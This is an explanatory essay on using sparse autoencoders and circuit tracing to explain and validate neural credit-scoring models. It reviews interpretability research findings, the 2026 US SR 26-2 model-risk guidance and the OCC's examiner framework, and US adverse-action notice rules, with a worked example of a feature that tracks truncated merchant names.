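### Meaningful labels in untrained networks

An interpretability metric is suspect if it gives a random network the same score as a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a label for each of 100 sampled features per SAE, then used the label to judge which highlighted words activated the feature.

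In many settings, the labels for features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the same word received a different random input vector each time it occurred. A random network's activations still carry information about which word it was given, which is enough to produce features with neat labels. An untrained transaction model would probably also yield features for "supermarket" and "salary", because those words are in the payment descriptions.

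Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. They found a difference by measuring how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

*H* = −Σ *π*(*v*) log *π*(*v*)

Here *π*(*v*) is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token *v*. A feature active on a single token has *H* = 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has *H* = log 8, or about 2.08. *H* rose in the later layers of trained networks, as one would expect if features became more abstract, but stayed low in random networks. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features collapsed when they randomised GPT-2, though the labels could still score well.

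A validator therefore has two workable controls but should give little weight to a high average label score. In finance, comparison with an untrained copy of the model had already exposed Roy and colleagues' withdrawn result on market states as a false success.

### What the reconstruction loses

The usual measure of an SAE's accuracy is explained variance,

EV = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (variance of the activations)

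The four designs in the table above left 11% to 17% of the variation unexplained. How much that matters depends on how the network uses the missing part. Suppose a layer has two independent directions with variances of 9 and 1, and the SAE rebuilds the first perfectly and misses the second. The SAE explains 90% of the layer's variance, but it explains none of the credit score if the score depends only on the second direction.

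Researchers therefore also substitute the reconstruction for the original activations and measure the damage to the network's output. Heap and colleagues divide the increase in prediction error by the increase from setting the activations to zero, so 0 means no damage. This measure is closer to what a lender needs, but it is an average and can hide losses in unusual cases. Smith and colleagues trained their harmful-intent probe once on the original activations and once on the reconstruction. With the reconstruction, the probe's AUC was 0.0018 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, a drop more than 25 times as large. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced the larger drop only to 0.039. A bank should therefore measure the loss separately for applicants with unusual records, such as recent immigrants or the self-employed.

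Good reconstruction is not evidence of good features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with some parts left random performed nearly as well as trained ones. Kantamneni and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in classification from newer SAE designs, and in a later post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to usefulness.

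An analyst can at least see how much of an applicant's score an explanation leaves unexplained, and can decline to rely on it when that share is large.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the standard criteria for a circuit identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The network was small enough for the researchers to check every possible circuit.

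Of these circuits, 85 gave the right answer every time when run alone. On average, each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in 535.8 different ways, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations of one very simple behaviour. The researchers also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could be carrying out each step. They then changed those neurons' values to see whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and together they could be matched to neurons in 159 ways.

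That result is relevant to the replacement test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento" after researchers replaced Texas with California. Passing such a test rules out many explanations, but more than one may remain.

The median number of explanations grew from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. The number fell as the network learned more tasks at once, up to about four, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Real models learn far more than four tasks, so they may be less ambiguous than these toy networks. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to real models, but they think anyone who claims they don't should explain why. In a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

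They also reply pragmatically that an explanation may be good enough without being unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. This is often true for a refused applicant, because two circuits that start from the same late payment lead to the same reason. A validator has more cause for concern, because two circuits that give the same results for every applicant tested so far may differ on the next one.

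### The five requirements

Faithfulness has the most support of the five requirements for an explanation. Interventions confirm that particular features affect outputs, and the reproducible features carry most of the signal. This evidence supports citing a named feature that an analyst has ablated in the case at hand, but it doesn't support a complete account of a score or the claim that a concept was irrelevant because its feature was inactive.

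Absorption can make an explanation name one bookmaker when the model responded to gambling in general. This failure of specificity is easy to overlook, and nobody has measured how often it happens in a credit model.

The evidence suggests that a second analyst who starts from the network alone may not reproduce the explanation, because they may train a different dictionary and settle on a different circuit. The analyst can repeat the calculation if the lender provides its SAE, thresholds and labels. Repeating a SHAP calculation similarly requires the lender's reference population.

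Features have proved unstable even when researchers train a new SAE on an unchanged network, although pooling helps. Stability after retraining the credit model itself is a harder test and appears not to have been tried. The clarity of the labels to refused applicants also appears to be untested, since language models graded the labels in these experiments.

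## The 2026 US guidance on model validation

Model validation is the easiest place for a bank to start using internal features. Validators are specialists who can test a doubtful label before relying on it, and a wrong guess wastes their time but does not cause an applicant to lose a loan. In the United States, the main official text on validation is the Federal Reserve's letter SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) on 17 April 2026. It replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011.

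### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The three agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to smaller banks that rely on many complex models or do business outside ordinary community banking. The earlier text, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), had no size threshold, although it allowed a community bank with few models to do much less. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) gives the old threshold as $1 billion, but that figure does not appear in the 2011 text.

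SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies theories from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. The word "complex" is new to the definition, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. The guidance also excludes generative AI, but it still covers other neural networks, such as one that estimates default risk from transactions.

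The agencies want a bank's effort to match the risk of each model. A model has more inherent risk when it is more complex, relies on more assumptions or uses weaker data. Its materiality depends on how much business its output affects and what the bank uses it for. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may do little more than list the model and watch its performance. A transaction network that decides most card applications would have high inherent risk and high materiality, so it calls for thorough validation.

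| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Theories behind a model | Statistical, economic, financial or mathematical | Statistical, economic or financial |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Who validates | Generally people with no part in developing or using the model | Rigour matters more than organisational structure |
| Support for the design | Published research and sound industry practice | Theory for some models, other assessments for others |
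| Checks on data feeds and code | A passage on "process verification" | No separate passage |

The tone has also changed. In 2011 the agencies repeatedly wrote what banks "should" do, while in 2026 they mostly describe what "sound practice involves".

### What it means to satisfy guidance

According to the agencies, SR 26-2 contains no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism. In a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices stemming from poor management of model risk. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) words this slightly differently, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism.

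The principle is older than SR 26-2. An OCC rule in the Federal Register (2021) already barred the agency's examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, although they could cite guidance as an example of sound conduct. The OCC declined to treat such examples as safe harbours, so a bank gains no automatic protection by using a technique that SR 26-2 mentions. In practice, the 2011 guidance had more influence than its legal status suggests. Orrick notes that it led banks to invest heavily in compliance, and that the OCC had recently indicated that the guidance was being read more rigidly than intended.

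A binding rule made the larger legal change. Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* (2026) describes it as the first rule to give "unsafe or unsound practices" a binding regulatory definition. Under the rule, in the Federal Register (2026) and effective from 2 November 2026, a practice is unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and has caused, or is likely to cause, material financial harm. A bank does not have to follow best practice to be prudent.

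Examiners apply a lower standard to a "matter requiring attention", a formal criticism that the bank has to address. According to the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), they may issue one for an imprudent practice if they could reasonably expect it to cause material financial harm under foreseeable conditions. They may also issue one for an actual violation of banking or banking-related law. They can raise lesser weaknesses as "supervisory observations", which the bank does not have to act on.

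The Federal Reserve did not join the rule, but it has comparable standards for its own staff. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) requires "a significant probability of significant harm" to a bank's finances before examiners issue a matter requiring attention on safety grounds. The memo dates from April, and the Federal Reserve published a further update in September.

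Opponents of the OCC and FDIC rule argued that weak policies and documentation can give early warning of losses. The two agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has since urged regulators to scrap the limits on bank examiners because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. The opponents' argument is somewhat persuasive for model validation, which is meant to find errors before they cause losses.

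No agency certifies models or explanation methods under SR 26-2, so a bank can "satisfy" it only in the loose sense that its validators can defend their checks as adequate for how much depends on the model. It therefore makes sense to judge internal features by whether they help validators find errors that other methods miss.

### Conceptual soundness and "interpretability measures"

Conceptual soundness is fairly simple to assess for a scorecard, because a credit officer can explain why high card utilisation should predict default. Nobody has a comparable theory of why each parameter in a transaction network should have its value.

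In SR 26-2, the agencies acknowledge this difficulty. They write that evaluating theoretical construction may be important for some models, but that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for others. The 2011 guidance did not mention interpretability, and it discussed benchmarking mainly under monitoring.

This sentence is the guidance's strongest support for internal features, but the support is modest. The agencies do not define an interpretability measure or name a technique, so SHAP values and partial dependence plots fit as well as sparse autoencoders do. Because the sentence uses "or", a bank can benchmark its network against boosted trees and skip interpretability. "More practical" also does not mean sufficient, and the agencies add that it is sound practice to evaluate the quality and extent of the evidence behind a model. The consultancy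 KPMG treats both kinds of assessment as ways to examine a model's construction. A sparse autoencoder suits that purpose better than SHAP in one respect, because SHAP does not use the network's internal activations.

Validators can also combine benchmarking with internal features. Suppose a transaction network and a boosted-tree model give similar scores to most applicants. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that a good match can give a bank "a false degree of comfort". Two models trained on the same faulty data may well agree. Where the models disagree, the benchmark alone does not explain why. A validator could take the 500 applicants whose scores differ most and look for internal features that are unusually active in their records. That would narrow the search for a cause to a few patterns that the network uses and the trees may not.

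An internal-feature report cannot supply the missing theory. If a feature for late-night payments raises predicted risk, the validator has learned something about the network but still has to decide whether such payments should predict default. They may indicate gambling or only shift work. A credit officer could reasonably reject shift work as a basis for lending even if it predicted default in the training data. The report is useful because it breaks down a large network's behavior into smaller claims that someone who knows lending can assess.

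For conventional input variables, SHAP and plain testing already do much of this. Validators can change one or more inputs and check whether the score moves by a reasonable amount. The 2011 guidance called this sensitivity analysis and recommended it for finding unexpected interactions. But on raw transactions, SHAP divides the prediction among thousands of small pieces of data, and an analyst has to decide how to group them. The best reason to use an SAE in this part of validation is that it produces candidate groups the analyst may not have considered.

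### The rest of the validator's work

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened later. No account of a network's internals can show that its forecasts are right, but internal features can help locate the wrong ones. For each feature *j*, a validator can calculate

gapⱼ = observed default rate − average predicted risk

among borrowers for whom the feature is active. A large gap suggests that the network misjudges whatever the feature represents. The danger is the number of comparisons. With 10,000 features and a test that gives a false alarm 1% of the time, about 100 features would show a gap by chance. If the validator searches one half of the data and confirms the results on the other half, about one would remain. Banks can make the same comparison by region, product or type of account, without an SAE and without any doubt about what the groups mean.

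Monitoring is meant to catch changes after launch. Defaults can take a year or more to appear, but a bank can count active features every day. If a feature for overdraft fees drops from 12% of applications to 4% in a month, customers may have become more careful, or someone may have renamed the fee. Counting words in the payment descriptions might reveal the same change, and some banks already watch for shifts in the reasons that SHAP produces. The SAE was trained on old data, so it may have no feature for a new kind of payment. A rise in its reconstruction error would be a useful warning of this. When the bank retrains the credit model, it may have to start the counts again, because the old features may no longer apply.

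SR 26-2 has only a short passage on documentation. The 2011 guidance was more demanding and required documents that would let a person unfamiliar with a model understand how it worked, its assumptions and its limits. An internal-feature report could give such a reader a list of patterns that the network responds to, with the test supporting each one. The bank would also have to keep the SAE and its settings on file, as it does the reference population for SHAP. But neither internal features nor SHAP values show where the training data came from or why the developers rejected another design.

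Effective challenge is criticism by experts who are objective and have enough standing to get a model changed. In 2011 the agencies tied it to "incentives, competence, and influence", and in 2026 they referred to expertise, independence and standing. Internal features could strengthen the challenge, because developers can document only the risks they have thought of, while an SAE may turn up others. But whoever trains the SAE chooses its size, the model layer it is trained on and often its labels. If the developers make those choices, the validator is relying on evidence prepared by the people under review. The validator should at least be able to run new tests on the SAE and preferably train a second one. Validation teams are less likely to have the skills for this than experience with SHAP. The validator also needs the power to delay a launch, or the extra testing will achieve nothing.

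### A feature that tracks a formatting error

Suppose, for example, that a large bank has trained a network on transaction records to predict default. The validator trains an SAE on one of its layers and examines the features that raise predicted risk most. One has the automatic label "discount supermarkets", which sounds plausible. But the validator notices that in the records where this feature is most active, every merchant name is cut off after 12 characters. All of these records come from a smaller bank that the large bank bought some years ago, whose software shortened the names.

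The validator first tests the label by changing the records. When the validator cuts customers' full merchant names to 12 characters, the feature becomes active. Restoring the full names in the acquired bank's records makes the feature inactive, whether or not the customer shops at discount supermarkets. The feature therefore tracks the format of the data.

The validator next tests whether the feature matters. Of 10,000 past borrowers with known outcomes, 1,200 have the shortened names. The validator scores these 1,200 three times.

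| Measure for the 1,200 borrowers | Result |
|---|---|
| Average predicted risk, original records | 7.5% |
| Average predicted risk, feature ablated | 5.5% |
| Average predicted risk, full names restored | 5.2% |
| Observed default rate | 5.3% |

Ablating the feature lowers the average risk by 2.0 percentage points. As a control, the validator ablates random features of similar strength, and the average hardly changes. Restoring the names lowers the average risk by 2.3 points, so the feature accounts for about 87% of the effect. The rest of the effect must reach the score through other features or through the part of the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct.

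Outcomes analysis supports the finding. The network predicted 90 defaults in this group, but only 64 borrowers defaulted. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,200 × 0.075 × 0.925), or about 9, so the gap of 26 is almost three standard deviations and unlikely to be chance. The validator then learns that the acquired bank used to lend carelessly, which is why shortened names predicted default in the training data. That lending has since stopped. The figures cover only approved borrowers, so they do not show how many good applicants the bank refused because of the error.

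Ablating the feature every time the network scores an applicant would be quick, but it would leave about 13% of the effect and make the SAE part of the lending system. The bank would do better to restore the full names before scoring as a temporary fix, then retrain the network on records in one format. Until the retrained network is ready, the bank can limit the model's use or have staff review refusals in the affected group.

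After retraining, the validator should shorten some merchant names again and check that the score stays the same. A new SAE with no feature for shortened names would not prove that the network has stopped using them, since an SAE can miss a concept that the network still uses. The new network may do slightly worse on the old test data, where the error helped predict default, so recent borrowers are the fairer test. Under SR 26-2, banks should consider risks that several models share, which here means checking every other model that uses the acquired bank's records.

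A simple comparison of predicted and observed defaults by source system would have revealed the same problem, but only if somebody had thought to make it. SHAP would have been less likely to prompt that comparison, because it could have spread the effect across hundreds of shortened names that each look like a different merchant. In a real case, the Google DeepMind team noticed a flaw in its training data because of a question-mark feature, although that data had nothing to do with lending.

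If the bank's managers ignored the finding, an OCC examiner might have little power to force a change. Overestimating the risk of some good customers loses business but probably would not materially harm a large bank's finances, so the examiner might be limited to a supervisory observation. The case for formal criticism would be stronger if the error made a large portfolio of risky loans look safe. It would also be stronger if the refusals broke a fair lending law, because an actual violation can support a matter requiring attention without proof of financial harm.

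### Whether the autoencoder is a model too

If validators use an SAE as evidence, someone may ask who validated the SAE. There is a good case that an SAE is itself a model under the wording of SR 26-2. It is a complex quantitative method that uses statistical estimation to learn thousands of features from data and turns activations into numerical strengths for those features. An error in those strengths can lead a bank to approve a faulty credit model. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies also generally see greater risk in models that help a bank meet regulatory requirements, and a bank might well present an SAE to its examiners as evidence of good practice. Similarly, the 2011 guidance called for rigor in benchmark models, which also check other models.

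The opposing case starts from the guidance's description of a model's purpose, which is to represent relationships in the real world, whereas an SAE represents another model. An SAE's output is not a forecast, so a feature strength of 2 cannot be checked against a later outcome. Validators also use many other statistical tools, including SHAP, and few banks would want to fully validate them all. If every tool for checking a model needed another tool to check it, the process would never end.

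The endless regress is the weakest of these objections. In the invented case, it ended when the validator changed the merchant names and ran the network again, a test that did not depend on the SAE being right. The lack of outcomes is more serious, but a bank can create some. It could train 20 copies of a small credit network, each on data with a different known error added, and give them to an analyst who does not know the errors. If the analyst finds 14 of the errors with the SAE, the detection rate is 70%. With only 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the result would be rough, but it would still be a better guide to the SAE's usefulness than its reconstruction error is.

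Since SR 26-2 is not enforceable, how a bank uses an SAE matters more than whether it lists the SAE as a model. An SAE that only suggests where to look needs little validation of its own if plain tests confirm each finding. But if a bank cites the SAE as evidence that its network ignores a customer's religion, there is no finding for a plain test to confirm. The bank would need to know how often the SAE misses a network's use of such traits, and it should also change the relevant payments directly and check whether the score changes. If the SAE runs as part of the lending system, as it would after permanent ablation, the bank should validate it together with the credit model, because it then affects every applicant's score.

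## Generative AI and the OCC's 2026 framework for examiners

Researchers have developed sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing mainly on language models, which are a form of generative AI. In footnote 3 of SR 26-2, the three agencies exclude generative AI from the guidance, along with agentic AI, meaning systems that act with little human involvement. A bank that uses a language model in lending therefore can't rely on the guidance's sentence about "interpretability measures", even though those measures are most advanced for language models.

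The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell counts the exclusion among the key changes from the 2011 guidance. The agencies excluded these models as "novel and rapidly evolving", but said that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should still determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, which left its examiners with less guidance specific to credit scoring.

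### A language model that only gives a score

Suppose a bank gives a language model a business borrower's file and uses only one number from the model's output, the risk of default. The agencies do not define generative AI in SR 26-2, so whether this model counts as generative AI is open to argument. The answer also depends on how the bank obtains the number.

| Design | Likely position under SR 26-2 |
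|---|---|
| The model writes a score as text | Outside |
| The bank reads the probabilities the model gives to "default" and "repay" as its next word | Unclear |
| The bank replaces the last layer with one that outputs a default probability, and trains the network on past loans | Probably inside |
| The model's internal features feed a logistic regression | Regression inside, language model unclear |

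The argument for including all four is that a model is defined as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a default risk is such an estimate, whatever produced it. The argument for excluding them is that the footnote refers to kinds of model and makes no exception for particular uses. The network that produces the score has the same billions of parameters as one that writes memos and is equally novel.

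The first argument is stronger for the third design, in which the bank replaces the network's last layer. The network can then no longer write text, its parameters stay fixed until the bank retrains it, and validators can compare its predictions with actual defaults. The argument is weakest for the first design, where slightly rewording the prompt may change the score.

The training method is a poor test of whether a model is generative AI. Nubank's nuFormer, for example, was first trained to predict the next token, as language models are. If that first stage made the network generative AI, a US bank could take its most complex credit model out of the guidance by changing how training starts. A bank gains little by arguing that its model is exempt anyway, because SR 26-2 is not enforceable. If a scoring model's status is in doubt, the sensible course is to validate it as though the guidance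 applied.

The design also affects how much internal features can explain. An attribution graph covers one output token. If the model writes 300 tokens of reasoning before its score, the graph for the score leads partly back to those tokens, and the analyst must then trace them back to the borrower's file.

Random sampling adds another difficulty. If the model gives "high risk" a probability of 0.7 and "low risk" 0.3, and the software picks between them at random in those proportions, two runs on the same file will disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. Internal features can explain the log odds of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, but not which answer the software picked. The bank avoids both problems if it reads the probabilities directly, before the model writes anything, or if it replaces the last layer.

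### What the OCC gave its examiners

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework for its bank examiners. Following an executive order from the same autumn, the OCC uses "super intelligence" (SI) for everything that US law had called artificial intelligence, as well as its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". An ordinary boosted-tree credit model can therefore count as SI, although AI researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people.

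The OCC issued the guidance in SR 26-2 as its own Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). In a footnote to the new framework, the OCC says that the bulletin's principles apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the framework is "more applicable" to generative or agentic AI. The wording allows some overlap, so an examiner reviewing a language model that only gives scores could reasonably consult both.

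The framework has even less force over banks than SR 26-2. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the framework sets no supervisory expectations and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks can use it to learn what examiners may ask, but it gives them no requirements to satisfy. The OCC plans to update it regularly, so the questions may soon change.

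The OCC groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars. The examples in the table involve an invented system that drafts loan memos.

| Pillar | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Actions the system may take | It may draft a memo but not set a credit limit |
| Risk | Consequences of an unfit output or action | A false statement could lead to a wrongful refusal |
| Control | Safeguards against improper actions | A loan officer approves every memo |
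| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named executive answers for it |
| Resilience | Detection of failures and recovery from them | Officers can write memos themselves |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | Validators compare memos with loan files |

Examiners are to pay most attention to the consequences of failure. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. A language model whose score decides applications would therefore need strong controls even if a bank could explain it well.

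None of the sixteen components is devoted to explainability, but the subject comes up under other headings, according to Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). For example, explainability is one of the factors a bank could consider when classifying risk, along with the reversibility of a decision, its effect on customers and the sensitivity of the data. Presumably a model that nobody can explain belongs in a higher risk class.

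This gives banks a reason to use internal features, but also an incentive to overstate what those features show. A list of well-labelled features may persuade a risk committee that it understands a model, even though untrained networks can produce such lists too. Before a bank lowers a model's risk class on this evidence, it should run the model on its own loan files with those features ablated and confirm that the output changes as predicted.

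The other heading is compliance. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC holds that SI does not change a bank's legal obligations, but that its complexity and opacity may make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation. An examiner who wants reasons for a credit denial would therefore look to the credit statutes rather than the framework.

The OCC suggests only that "certain" model risk management principles may be instructive. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of its checks to how quickly a system changes, whether it gives the same answer to the same input, and whether a third party keeps updating it. Frequent updates are a particular problem for an SAE trained on an earlier version. After each update, a bank could rerun the same 500 old loan files and compare the reconstruction error and the effects of ablation with the previous version's. If either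 has changed much, the old labels are no longer safe to use.

The rigor and independence of testing should depend on how material the use is. A bank may also document what a system is for, which data it can access and when a person must review its output. Internal features describe a computation rather than its permitted use, so they add little to that record and fit better among the test results.

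On 23 November, Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework does not address the risk of AI refusing creditworthy applicants without a clear reason (*Watchdog says OCC’s AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, atomtabloid, 2026). The criticism is slightly overstated, because the OCC does mention the difficulty of explaining outcomes. But Better Markets is right that the OCC lets banks decide what to do about it.

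The group also finds the framework inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk, and this criticism has some merit. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and does not require a separate "risk appetite", the amount of risk a bank is willing to accept. Yet in its discussion of governance, it suggests that a bank's board may establish a separate risk appetite for SI.

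In a broader report the same month, Better Markets called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI and for independent audits of lending models. To examine internal features, the auditors would need lenders or their suppliers to give them access to the models' parameters.

### The promised consultation and the state guide

When the agencies issued SR 26-2 in April 2026, they said they would publish a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. They do not appear to have published it by early December. Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* quotes an OCC report that lists "lack of explainability" among the challenges of more advanced AI, along with validation methods that are still evolving.

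Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee did issue a different request for information in 2026. Better Markets' *Response to the House Financial Services Committee Democrats' Request for Information* (2026) is dated 14 August. Answers to that request may influence legislation, but they are not part of the agencies' process for revising SR 26-2.

*AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the federal agencies, which spent the year putting agentic AI outside their guidance, with state attorneys general, who want Congress to move the opposite way. State bank supervisors already have their own guide. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group published it in September, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

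State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Many of these banks are too small for SR 26-2 to be very relevant, so the state guide may matter more to them. Such a bank should check whether the guide's questions call for explanations of single outputs or only of the system as a whole, because the answer affects which models it can safely buy. A vendor's general description might be enough to explain the system as a whole but not a single output.

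### Models a bank cannot open

A bank that rents a closed language model never sees the activations, so it can't train an SAE on them or ablate anything.

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that vendors may withhold code, data or methodology, but say the principles of model risk management still apply. Sound practice includes understanding a vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance, and monitoring its results after launch. Either the bank's own staff or outside parties can validate the model. Because of footnote 3, these passages apply to generative models only by analogy, but the analogy is sensible. The OCC's framework includes third-party and vendor risk as one of the components under assurance.

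The cheapest response is for a bank to test only the model's inputs and outputs. It can compare the model's scores with later defaults and submit pairs of applications that differ in one fact. If the answer stays the same in all of 1,000 pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex, the bank can be 95% confident that the true rate of changed answers is below about 0.3%, provided the pairs resemble its real applications. With 100,000 applications a year, that rate still allows up to about 300 people whose sex changed the outcome.

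These tests do not depend on anyone's labels, and they measure the outcome that matters legally and to the applicant. However, they can find only the faults that somebody thought to test for. A tester would think to vary the applicant's sex, as here, but might not think to vary the spelling of a surname. The comparison with defaults is also slow, and the vendor may have replaced the model by the time enough borrowers have defaulted.

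A vendor could instead run an SAE on its own model and send the bank a report with each answer, listing the active features and how much each contributed. The bank would get some view of the computation, and the vendor would keep its parameters secret. But the vendor would choose the dictionary, the labels and the threshold for including a feature, and it would benefit from a report that reassures the bank.

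A bank can check part of such a report from outside. Suppose the model recommends refusal with a probability of 0.60, and the vendor's report attributes 0.8 of the log odds to a feature for missed rent payments. Without that contribution, the probability should be about 0.40. The bank deletes the passages about rent and submits the file again. If the service returns only a recommendation, the bank has to estimate each probability from repeated runs. With 400 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is

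√(0.6 × 0.4 / 400 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 400) ≈ 0.035

The bank could easily detect a fall of 0.20 in the probability. But a feature that contributed only 0.1 would lower it by about 0.02, which the bank could not distinguish from chance. Deleting a passage also affects other features, so even an accurate report would not match the test result exactly.

The reports would be more useful if the vendor let the bank choose features to ablate and kept each version of the model and the SAE available for later checks. An outside validator with confidential access to the parameters could also train a second SAE. SR 26-2 gives some support for this arrangement because it allows validation by outside parties.

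With an open-weight model, the bank can do all of this itself and keep the same version for as long as it likes. For some models, such as Gemma, it can start from a published SAE. But if it trains the model further on its own loans, the activations change, and it must check that the SAE still reconstructs them well.

A validator needs to know more about an open-weight model than its parameters. Under SR 26-2, a bank should understand the training data behind a vendor's product, but developers often publish a model's parameters without that data. The model's origin may matter too. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Wilkes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks about their use of advanced AI, including whether they deploy Chinese-developed technology. These questions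 don't amount to a ban, but some of the best public work on circuit tracing uses Qwen3, which comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a bank that wants to build on that work should expect to justify the choice.

A bank that let a closed model make the decision and used an open-weight model to explain it would repeat the mistake of lenders who explained a simple imitation of their complex model. Two language models can give the same answer for different reasons, so a feature found in an open-weight model such as Gemma can at most help the bank decide what to test in the closed model.

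The choice should depend on what the model does. If it only drafts memos, and a loan officer checks each statement against the file, a closed model with thorough outcome testing may be enough. If its score decides who gets a loan, an open-weight model has a clear advantage, because validators can test an explanation inside the network that made the decision. They would still need outcome tests, since an SAE may have no feature for the fact that mattered to the decision.

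## US adverse-action notices and the principal reasons for a refusal

A refused applicant, unlike a validator, cannot test a doubtful feature label. The applicant has only the lender's letter, and may use it to decide whether to dispute a record, pay off a debt or try another lender. US law regulates the letter's content in some detail.

### What the lender must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a creditor to notify the applicant of an adverse action and give a written statement of the specific reasons, as Judge Tate summarised in the federal appeal *Jochum v. Pico Credit Corporation*. The creditor can send the reasons with every refusal or tell applicants that they have a right to ask for them (Federal Reserve Board, 2011). Applicants can sue for damages, as the plaintiffs in *Jochum* did, so enforcement does not depend entirely on regulators.

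The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over from the Federal Reserve in July 2011 and republished in *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011). Section 1002.9(b)(2) requires the statement of reasons to be specific and to give the "principal reason(s)" for the action. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. Svea Ekonomi's reply that it had relied on an outside score would probably have been too vague in the United States.

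The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system produced the refusal, the lender may list only factors the system scored and must include every one that was a principal reason. It must give the actual reason even when the applicant may not see how a factor, such as "age of automobile", relates to creditworthiness. But it does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but considers more than four unlikely to help.

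The commentary also suggests two ways to select the reasons. In a scorecard where more points are better, the applicant's shortfall on factor *j* is

shortfallⱼ = average points for *j* in the reference population − applicant's points for *j*

The lender ranks the factors by how far the applicant's points on each one fall below the average for a reference population. That population can be all applicants, or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score. Any other method is acceptable if it produces substantially similar results. A neural network doesn't assign points to separate factors, so the lender has to use SHAP values or the contributions of internal features instead.

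Many refusals involve a person as well as a score. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer refuses the loan after a further assessment, the reasons must come from both the score and the assessment. If the refusal results from an automatic rule, such as one that refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, the lender must name that specific factor.

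The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately requires a lender that used a credit score in its decision to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB does not accept these factors as a substitute for the reasons ECOA requires, because they explain the score rather than the lender's own decision. A lender that combined a credit-bureau score with its own transaction network would need to provide both the key factors and the reasons for its decision.

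### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

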